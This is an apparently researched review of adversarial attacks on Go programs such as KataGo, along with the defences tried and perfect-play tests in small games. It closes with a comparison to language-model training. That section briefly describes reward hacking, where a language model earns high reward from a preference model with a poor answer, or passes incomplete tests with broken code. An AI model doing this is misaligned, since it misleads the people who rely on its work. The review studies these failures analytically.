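The first successful attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It needed 20.4 GPU-days of training, about 0.13 per cent of KataGo's own. The attacker secures a small corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far ahead. KataGo passes as if the game were won, and the attacker passes too, ending the game. Tromp-Taylor scoring treats the scattered stones as alive, so most of the area around them counts for neither player and the attacker wins with its small corner.

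An obvious objection is that KataGo lost only because of the scoring rule. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and give KataGo the game. Some critics suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned, or was configured, to play like a human.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all such settings. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained on these rules more often than on almost any others. These rules differ slightly from plain Tromp-Taylor scoring because the program first removes stones inside areas that are provably safe for the other side. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, and it predicted an average lead of 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

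The reply is right on the narrow point, since KataGo lost by the standard it had trained on. But because of the objection, the attack is still only limited evidence about KataGo's skill at Go. The attack also barely works when KataGo uses search. The attacker's win rate fell to 15 per cent when KataGo used 8 visits, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

The team then wrote a patch that forbids KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own safe territory. The attacker lost all 1,600 games against the patched version. However, the patch created a new weakness in seki, a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones. The right choice there may be to pass, but the patched program has to move and lose its stones. Another attacker, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these positions.

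### Encircled groups

When the team repeated the training against the patched program, the new attacker found a weakness unrelated to scoring. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join into a closed ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, often by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the ring has no escape. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10, and the ring became impossible to save only at move 189.

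This cyclic attack also works against the original, unpatched KataGo, even with a great deal of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used only 600 visits. The team estimates that KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits, while 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which does not change the conclusion. Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's total, already won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

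More search helps KataGo but does not fully protect it from the attacker. A Go expert on the team examined ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker and found the last winnable position in each. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with the 1,600 visits it had used in those games, but a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits. Avoiding the fully trained attacker's traps requires looking further ahead. In games this attacker won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also tested KataGo with 1 billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

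### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker against two programs it had never played in training. The attacker's search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, often wrongly. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). With so few wins, the true rates could be from about 3 to 12 per cent against Leela Zero and from 1 to 8 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

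Even a few wins are surprising, because the attacker is otherwise a very weak player and the best human players almost never beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo at the settings used. The attacker played more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the attacker's game records and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since repeated the attack against ELF OpenGo, SAI and Tencent's FineArt. Because a human can carry out the attack, it cannot depend on one exact sequence of moves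 or on tiny numerical quirks of a single network.

### Adding meaningless stones

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network fail, such as a picture with a few changed pixels. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for similar inputs in Go. They added one or two "meaningless" stones to a position, where they did not affect the outcome, and checked whether a program then chose a bad move. In one example, two such stones changed KataGo's preferred move from E1 to E11 when it used 50 visits. The method succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against networks without search and more than 58 per cent of the time against programs with 50 visits.

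Wang and colleagues consider these positions unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just played a bad move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play such a move would find it easier to make KataGo resign instead. Fifty visits is also fewer than the team thought KataGo needed to be superhuman. The perturbations therefore reveal less than the cyclic attack about how KataGo would perform in a real game. But they show that a strong network's choice can depend on details that should not matter, and they test many more kinds of position than one strategy can.

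### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu, KataGo's designer, responded to the cyclic attack in December 2022. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, then started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

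*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks that had received more of this training, along with two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lets every part of the board exchange information directly with every other part. The team trained new attackers against each defence. The last column of the table gives the attacker's training compute, including that of the earlier attackers it started from, as a share of the defender's.

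| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
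| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, describes the new "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no reason. KataGo could normally recapture one stone, but here that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo's network has an input that marks such forbidden moves, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal. The attack quickly becomes less effective above about 1,000 visits.

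In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91 per cent to zero, and the cyclic attacker's at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. But a new attacker that used a larger, oblong ring produced the May 2024 results in the table. It took only 293 further GPU-days of training, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo's network. Pelrine then used the large ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

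In each of the nine rounds of retraining, the retrained version soon won more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on, but a new attacker then found another ring. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as many as the retraining. The final version gained some protection with more search, as one attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, according to the team's project page *Iterated adversarial training*. Retraining lowered the program's strength in ordinary play by about 107 Elo points.

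The transformer result needs more caution, because the program had much less training than KataGo and its attacker used over four times as much compute as the program did. The program was still strong enough to beat professionals in two of three games with 65,536 visits. It lost the third because of a difficult opening that KataGo had learned only after Wu added positions from it by hand.

Tseng and colleagues also define a standard that does not depend on compute. They call a program human-robust if it never loses a game through a blunder that a competent human would have avoided. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because they lose to attacks that an amateur can answer correctly almost every time.

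### KataGo's defences since 2024

Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because this would have required changes to their software. By August 2026, KataGo had also released a transformer-based network design. The Go analysis service AI Sensei adopted it, and its announcement, *Transformers are here*, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

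Neither improvement shows that the new networks would resist an attacker trained against them. New attacks kept succeeding as KataGo grew stronger, and the earlier transformer was vulnerable too. KataGo's record suggests it can learn to defend against any attack its developers know about. It is not known how much effort the next attack would take against a 2026 network.

### Objective, training or architecture?

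KataGo appears to lose the cyclic games because it misjudges the position, not because it pursues something other than a win. Its predicted chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. Programs with different objectives also share the weakness. Leela Zero trained only on wins, SAI learned the chance of winning at every komi, and KataGo's search also rewards points.

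KataGo's preference for extra points might still make it easier to trap. At one stage of training, the attacker beat KataGo's later networks but did worse against a very early one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, some of which happened to save its stones, while the stronger networks played where they could gain more. This can only be part of the explanation, because Leela Zero also loses to the cyclic attack even though it gains nothing from extra points.

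The objective did cause a clear failure in the attacker. While training for the gift attack, the attacker learned to prolong games with capturing fights until they reached the 900-move limit, where the software scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues feared that it might win from positions it would lose if the game were played out. They gave every game that reached the limit a utility of −1, the same as a loss before points were included, and the share of such games fell from 59 to 22 per cent. It fell to zero only when they lowered the utility to −1.6. Including points, a heavy defeat could have a utility as low as −1.35, so at −1 stalling was still better for the attacker than losing badly.

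Wu first hypothesised that the architecture was to blame. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, so in a ring the same information can come round again. If the network does not track which liberties it has already counted, it may count one several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety. Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside KataGo. Changing a single stone to open the ring hardly altered the position, but it strongly changed two or three of the 256 channels in the network's 26th layer. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels.

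The transformer has the same weakness, so convolutions are not necessary for it. In one position on a smaller board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning at 512 visits. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 2 per cent. The original attacker, without further training, also won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a commenter who had blamed convolutions said he seemed to have been wrong.

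Architecture may still matter somewhat. In a comparison run, a convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. The transformer had only 16 layers and kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and self-play method, so a deeper or more different design might do better. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a hybrid of the two designs handled known cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but still misjudged some.

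The remaining explanation is training, because rings of this kind are very rare in normal games and self-play gives a program little incentive to build them. In theory, idealised self-play converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but a real program visits only a tiny fraction of possible positions. Both the transformer and the comparison network became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger, so ordinary self-play was not correcting the error. When KataGo trained on cyclic positions, it quickly learned to handle those particular ones.

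However, missing examples cannot be the whole explanation, because a human who understands one ring can defend against nearly all of them, while KataGo still misjudges new rings after training on many. The number of examples a network needs depends on how well it generalises, so training coverage and architecture are not fully separate explanations. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) raises the question of whether changes to AlphaZero's training algorithm could make its networks more robust. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. If either worked with the same network design, that would be good evidence that self-play was the main cause.

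The attacks may not all have the same cause. KataGo's developer pointed out in the *Beyond the Board* discussion that the attack on the transformer and one of the attacks on the retrained KataGo were still cyclic. The gift attack seems different. Pelrine found that it works only if KataGo searches enough to rate the gift highly but too little to find the reply that punishes it. He could carry out the attack against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

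### Chess: human moves and learned look-ahead

Two further lines of research have used Leela Chess Zero, the chess program built from Leela Zero's code. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues used its network design for Maia, a program that predicts the move a human would play, including mistakes. They trained nine versions, each on online games by players at a different rating level. The versions matched about half of the human moves, more than Leela Chess Zero or the conventional engine Stockfish did, and each did best on players near the rating it had trained on. Maia chooses its moves without searching ahead. Its successor, Maia-2 (2024), uses one network for all skill levels and takes both players' ratings as input.

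Maia changes the training target much more than Leela Zero Score did, since it gets no reward for winning. It also shows that a very strong program is not necessarily a good model of human play, even in positions where the program and a human would both find sensible moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network, run without its tree search, only recognises familiar patterns or also calculates. They chose puzzles with one clearly best line of play and replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activity on the square of a future move often damaged the choice of the current move far more than replacing it elsewhere. A simple classifier reading the network's activity could also predict the best move two turns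 ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

The network had therefore learned some look-ahead in these positions, which is evidence against describing its policy as habit alone. The puzzles were all ones the network solved, so they do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to seven steps ahead and of alternative lines, but the effect varied greatly between positions.

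## How far results on a 9x9 board can be generalised

Most of the experiments with changed objectives used a 9x9 board, while the attacks on KataGo used the full 19x19 board. The rules are the same on both, so applying the 9x9 results to the full board is a fairly small extrapolation. Applying any result from Go to a system such as a language model is a much larger one, because that system may have no exact rules, fixed opponent or certain reward. Evidence that results carry over from 9x9 to 19x19 does not support applying them to such a system.

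### What changes with the size of the board

| | 7x7 | 9x9 | 19x19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, and largest margin before komi | 49 | 81 | 361 |
| Average length of a self-play game | about 28 moves | about 47 moves | 200 to 300 moves |
| Estimated fair komi (area scoring) | 9 | 7 | about 7 |
| Distance of the best programs from perfect play | Probably very small | Small in the main openings, uncertain elsewhere | Unknown |

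The game lengths for the small boards come from SAI's training runs, which include games that branched from the middle of earlier ones, so complete games are somewhat longer. The komi for 19x19 comes from *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, where lightvector calls 7 points "pretty much fair in practice".

On 9x9, a single fight often decides the game. A 19x19 game usually has several fights at once, and a player has to judge which is most urgent and when to accept a loss in one place for a gain in another. Distant stones also matter more on the larger board, especially in ladders. Each layer of 3x3 filters carries information one point further, so a network needs 8 layers to connect opposite edges of a 9x9 board and 18 on 19x19.

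These differences could make playing for points less or more risky on the full board. A larger board has more places where a player can gain a point without endangering anything elsewhere. But it also has more unsettled fights, so a program can more easily misjudge whether it is far enough ahead to start collecting points.

At its strongest point-seeking setting, SAI won 0.5 per cent of its games as Black against an ordinary copy of itself. This was its worst result at that setting, and it probably depends on the small board, where steady play leaves Black half a point short. On 19x19, both players' small errors add up to much more than half a point, so steady play as Black should win far more often.

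### How close programs are to perfect play

On a solved board, researchers could distinguish a program that gives up points for safety from one that has misjudged the position. Solving a board means proving the value v, Black's winning margin when both sides play perfectly. This takes two proofs, one that Black wins at a komi of v − ½ and one that White wins at a komi of v + ½.

In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved most boards of up to 30 points under the repetition rule that Tromp-Taylor scoring uses. Their solver took 16 minutes on six of their machine's 192 threads to prove that Black can win all 25 points on 5x5. An earlier solver had needed more than five hours for the same board on slower hardware. The 5x6 board, which Black wins by 4 points with best play, took about 19 hours on all 192 threads.

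The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. Kharma and Schintke estimate that 6x6 would take at least 50 days on one machine, and they consider it out of reach without a better method. At the same rate of growth, 7x7 would take that machine roughly 3,000 years or more.

The proved values don't change smoothly with board size. Black wins all 24 points on 3x8 but only 5 on 3x9. On boards one line wide, the values from 1x9 to 1x15 repeat the pattern 0, 1, 2, 2. Continuing the pattern would give 2 for 1x16, but the proved value is 1.

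Small differences in the rules can matter as much. On a 4x7 board, Black wins by 28 points, the whole board, under an older solver's simpler repetition rule, but by only 12 under the stricter rule. In the decisive line, White makes a capture, and the stricter rule forbids Black from recapturing because that would recreate an earlier position. Every other move would leave Black's own group one move from capture, so Black has to pass. White then passes too, and White's group survives.

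Other researchers work on 7x7 Killall-Go, in which White wins by making one safe group and Black has to capture everything. According to *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025), the best solver for it uses a network trained to predict the size of a proof instead of who will win. This is another useful change of training target, but it does not prove the value of ordinary 7x7 Go.

The best evidence for boards from 7x7 to 9x9 is KataGo's opening books, which are large trees of analysed positions. On 7x7, the main lines hardly changed as the book grew fiftyfold, and its makers suspect that most of them are optimal. On 8x8, KataGo changed its evaluation of several early variations. KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries* warns that a search can still be wrong about some positions after millions of visits. In the 9x9 books, some moves are still uncertain as early as move 2.

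KataGo's 9x9 opening books grew by about 70 per cent in February 2026. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most openings rated as draws at the fair komi kept that rating, but some deeper positions changed from a win to a loss.

An evaluation that stays stable for years can still be wrong. For decades, most published analyses put Black's advantage on 7x7 at 9 points under Japanese rules. In 2020, players using KataGo found a cut for White that lowers it to 8, as KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) explains. One of the books, for 6x5, has a proof available. It uses a komi of 4, which matches Kharma and Schintke's value, although an earlier proof under the simpler repetition rule gave the same number.

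Nearly perfect play also makes programs harder to compare. According to the notes to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, strong programs mostly draw at the fair komi, and the remaining results depend heavily on which openings each program happens to have learned. A change of objective could therefore look harmless on 9x9 because both versions draw, or harmful because one version played a bad opening.

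### Which 7x7 results held on 9x9

Morandin and colleagues called it "at least dubious" that their 7x7 results would generalise, because a program can learn almost perfect play on such a small board. Their 9x9 experiments tested whether they would.

| Finding on 7x7 | Result on 9x9 |
|---|---|
| Training with branched games reaches very strong play | Held in both runs |
| The network estimates the lead accurately near the end of a game | Held |
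| Separate runs agree on the fair komi | Held |
| The best networks open with the moves that experts consider perfect | Unclear, as the two runs preferred different openings |
| Some networks beat each other in circles | Held, and became more common as training went on |
| A moderate point-seeking setting leaves most networks as strong as before | Did not hold, as SAI won fewer games against an equal opponent |

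The 7x7 experiments correctly indicated that the method would work on 9x9, but they understated its drawbacks because margins between good players are so small on 7x7. The step from 9x9 to 19x19 is much larger, so the 9x9 figures could also understate the drawbacks on 19x19.

### SAI on the full board

Morandin and colleagues expected SAI's adjustable settings to be most useful on 19x19. The project began a public training run for that board, with volunteers contributing games. SAI's developers warned in its documentation that the program would be "quite weak for many months" on 19x19.

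Users followed the run in the forum thread *New networks Leela Zero, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2020, the run was moving to networks with 12 blocks and 256 filters. One user posted a game in which SAI's 285th network correctly read a ladder that the second version of ELF OpenGo misread.

Another user tried SAI on an endgame problem in which only exact play wins. With μ below 0.2, SAI chose the same move as other strong programs. With λ at 0.1 and μ at 0.5, outside the range its designers had defined, the user found SAI more accurate than KataGo. But SAI still misjudged a group of ten stones, and an endgame specialist in the thread said SAI had not solved the problem.

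These reports cover only the early months of the run, and one problem cannot show how many wins SAI gives up for its extra points on 19x19. Measuring that would take controlled matches like those the team ran on 9x9.

KataGo is better evidence that a program can value points on a 19x19 board and still be very strong, because its search gives points some weight on every board size. But none of the shorter runs in the Jane Street paper removed only this weight, so they can't show how much it reduces strength on 19x19, or whether the reduction is different on 9x9.

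### Training one network on many board sizes

Each of Leela Zero's networks works on only one board size. KataGo avoids this by calculating the policy for each point with the same small set of weights, however many points there are. One input plane marks which points belong to the board.

The network also has to know how large the board is, because the same local pattern can mean different things on different boards. Each channel, the output of one filter, has a value at every point. At several places in the network, KataGo summarises each channel with three numbers:

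- its mean over the board;
- its mean multiplied by (b − 14)/10, where b is the width of the board;
- its maximum.

If a channel's mean is 0.2, the second number is −0.1 on 9x9, 0 on 14x14 and +0.1 on 19x19. Later layers can use that difference to adjust for board size. The value output replaces the maximum with a term that depends on the square of the width, because possible scores grow with the board's area.

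After the first two days of KataGo's 2019 run, half the games used the 19x19 board. The rest ranged from 9x9 to 18x18, with larger boards more common, so 9x9 made up just under 1 per cent of all games. According to a post in *Crazy Stone is playing on CGOS 9x9*, 9x9 made up about 4 per cent of games and only 1 to 2 per cent of computation in a later run, so much of KataGo's strength on 9x9 presumably comes from what it learned on other boards.

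This transfer was incomplete. When KataGo's developers tried to build their 9x9 books in early 2023, the ordinary network misevaluated many important variations. Three months of extra 9x9 training on a few home GPUs made the network far stronger at that size.

A similar approach works in Othello. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) describes earlier work with graph networks, which can learn from boards 5 to 16 squares wide because they represent a board as a set of connected points.

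KataGo shows that much of what a network learns about Go is useful on several board sizes. This gives weaker support for applying conclusions about SAI's 9x9 networks, which were trained on one board size, to programs that play on another. But KataGo makes such conclusions easy to test, because researchers could change the weight on points in one network and measure the effect on every board from 9x9 to 19x19.

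### Attacks and blind spots on small boards

The researchers who beat KataGo with encircled groups trained their attackers on 19x19, so the attackers' win rates do not measure how well such attacks would work on 9x9. A smaller board has less room for a ring of stones and the attacker's stones around it, and a search of the same size covers more of the remaining game. These differences should make the attack harder, but they do not rule it out.

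*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, which added meaningless stones to Go positions, included one test on a 9x9 board. The game was NoGo, in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. The researchers attacked a network that played without search and had won all 1,000 of its games against an older type of program. In 10 of 20 games, they found a position in which added stones made the network choose a losing move that the weaker program could recognise as a mistake.

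A small board therefore does not by itself prevent a strong network from making simple errors. However, the researchers set up the position by hand and did not have to reach it in a real game. The network also had no search to correct its choice, so the test is weak evidence of how a 9x9 Go program with thousands of visits would play.

### Predicting large boards from small ones

Researchers can also train programs on several small boards, fit a formula and use it to predict the next size. Andy Jones did this for Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, he trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3x3 to 9x9, using about 500 GPU-hours in total. He set perfect play at an Elo rating of zero. Between the level of random play and that ceiling, the best rating R for a given amount of training is approximately

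R = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × n − 4,400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the width of the board.

Ten times as much computation adds about 510 Elo points, and each extra line on the board takes away 430. Setting R to zero gives the computation needed for perfect play:

log₁₀ C = (430 × n + 4,400) / 510.

For 9x9 Hex, this is about 10¹⁶ operations. Each extra line on the board multiplies the requirement by 10^(430/510), or about 7. Formulas fitted only to smaller boards also predicted results on larger ones well, and the error fell exponentially as Jones added more board sizes to the fit.

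If the formula held for boards up to 19x19, perfect play there would need about 280 million (7¹⁰) times as much computation as on 9x9. Jones tested no board larger than 9x9, and he thought the smooth relationship might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. He had avoided Go partly because rules such as the ban on repetition complicate the program. The proved values of small Go boards are another reason for caution, because they jump when the board grows by one line.

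*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found a similar relationship in Connect Four and Pentago, another game about making lines. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains why this is a power law. If each player has a strength γ and beats another with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), the Elo rating is proportional to log γ. So if the rating rises with the logarithm of computation, γ rises as a power of computation. Jones's figures give a power of 510/400, or about 1.3.

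When Neumann and Gros extended their curve to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both programs fell well below it. One explanation is that Go, chess and shogi are too different from the small games for the same curve to apply. Another is that DeepMind's networks were too small and trained for too long. If the curve does apply, networks up to 100 times larger would have reached higher ratings in the same training time. The comparison does not show which explanation is right, so extending a curve from one game to another is risky.

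These formulas predict only a program's strength. To predict how many wins a program would lose by playing for points, researchers would have to measure the wins lost per point gained on several board sizes, then check whether the trend holds on a larger board.

### Strong play and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp

Programs much stronger than people may still be far from perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) gives an example from the board game Awari. Two top programs were thought to be almost perfect until researchers checked them against a database of exact results and found that they had chosen a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases.

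*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) reports a similar check of programs trained by self-play, using Connect Four, for which an exact solver exists, and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

A Chomp solver gives each position a Grundy number, the smallest whole number not assigned to any position reachable in one move. This number is zero exactly when the player to move will lose against perfect play. A player in a winning position should therefore move to a position numbered zero.

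Kong and colleagues trained an ordinary AlphaZero program and a second version that also learned to copy the solver's moves. They recorded 60 self-play games for each and tested the networks on a few dozen randomly generated positions.

| Game | Training | Games without an error | Moves matching the solver | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 59% |
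| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9x10 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50% |
| Chomp, 9x10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10x11 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40% |
| Chomp, 10x11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |

In the recorded games on 9x9 and 10x10 Chomp boards, ordinary AlphaZero made the right move on every winning turn. The first player can win on a square board with a simple method: take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Adding one column makes the arms unequal, and the method fails. Anyone who tested only square boards would have concluded that AlphaZero learns Chomp perfectly.

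The second version on 10x11 made no errors from the normal start but missed 17 per cent of the random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect games never reach many of those positions, so the program got little training on them. KataGo's errors with encircled groups probably have a similar cause.

The experiment also shows how a correct reward can produce wrong training labels. In ordinary Connect Four training, 814 of the recorded positions were lost for the player to move, according to the solver, but that player won from 117 of them because the opponent made a mistake. AlphaZero uses the final result of a game as the label for its positions, so a correctly recorded win gave each of those 117 positions the wrong label.

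The main results include no matches against strong players, so they are a better measure of distance from perfect play than of strength. Some of the Connect Four errors may be harmless, because the solver's score depends on speed and a losing player may have chosen a quicker loss. Kong and colleagues describe the second version's Connect Four play as "near-perfect" in a conference abstract, which is too generous because the program made at least one error in each of 60 games. They also warn against generalising beyond these two games.

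### From Go to language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning after training them on large amounts of text. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from another model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Each finding about Go depends on some feature of the game or the program, and language models share only some of them.

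| Finding in Go | Feature it depends on | Do language models share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs rewarded only for winning waste points | Very different results earn the same reward | Yes, if a checker only accepts or rejects answers |
| Playing for points costs wins | A proxy usually agrees with the goal but sometimes conflicts with it | Yes, but the goal often has no exact measure |
| SAI's settings change its play without retraining | An explicit search maximises a stated value | Usually not, though choosing the best of several answers with a scoring model is similar |
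| Attackers find rare, severe errors | They can play endlessly against an unchanging program with gaps in its training | Largely, but success can be harder to judge and developers can change the model |
| Ratings inflate and strength runs in circles | Players are trained or rated against each other | Only if models compete with each other |
| Small Hex boards predict larger ones | One number sets the size of the task while the rules stay the same | Rarely, as the length of a task is only a rough equivalent |

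The most important difference from language models is probably the certainty of the reward. Leela Zero Score's points margin was measured correctly, so the program could not raise its score by deceiving the scorer. A language model can sometimes earn a high reward with a poor answer that the preference model scores highly, or with broken code that passes incomplete tests. The experiments on points and wins cover conflicts between two correctly measured quantities but not the additional problem of faulty measurement, so they may understate the risks of training a language model on a proxy.

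AlphaGo Zero also differs from a language model in its starting point. It began with random moves, so it had no human habits to fall back on where its reward didn't distinguish between moves. A language model begins with patterns from human writing, so even if its reward covers only the correctness of an answer, it may still explain the answer clearly because people often do. Further training could weaken that habit, but Go programs that started from random play can't show how quickly.

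Go also has an opponent who benefits from mistakes. In self-play, a program that develops a common weakness will often lose because of it, and training then reduces the weakness. A language model answering a question usually has no opponent to exploit its errors, so an error that the reward doesn't penalise can persist even if it is common.

The numbers from Go therefore generalise much less than the existence of a problem. SAI's loss of about 220 Elo points has no meaning for a system that doesn't play games. But KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that people would easily see. A particular language model would still have to be tested to find out whether it makes such mistakes.

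Programming tasks with thorough tests and a second exact measure, such as running time, would allow a closer equivalent of the Go experiments. Researchers could train one model only to pass the tests and another to produce the fastest code, then count the tasks that the first model solves and the second fails.
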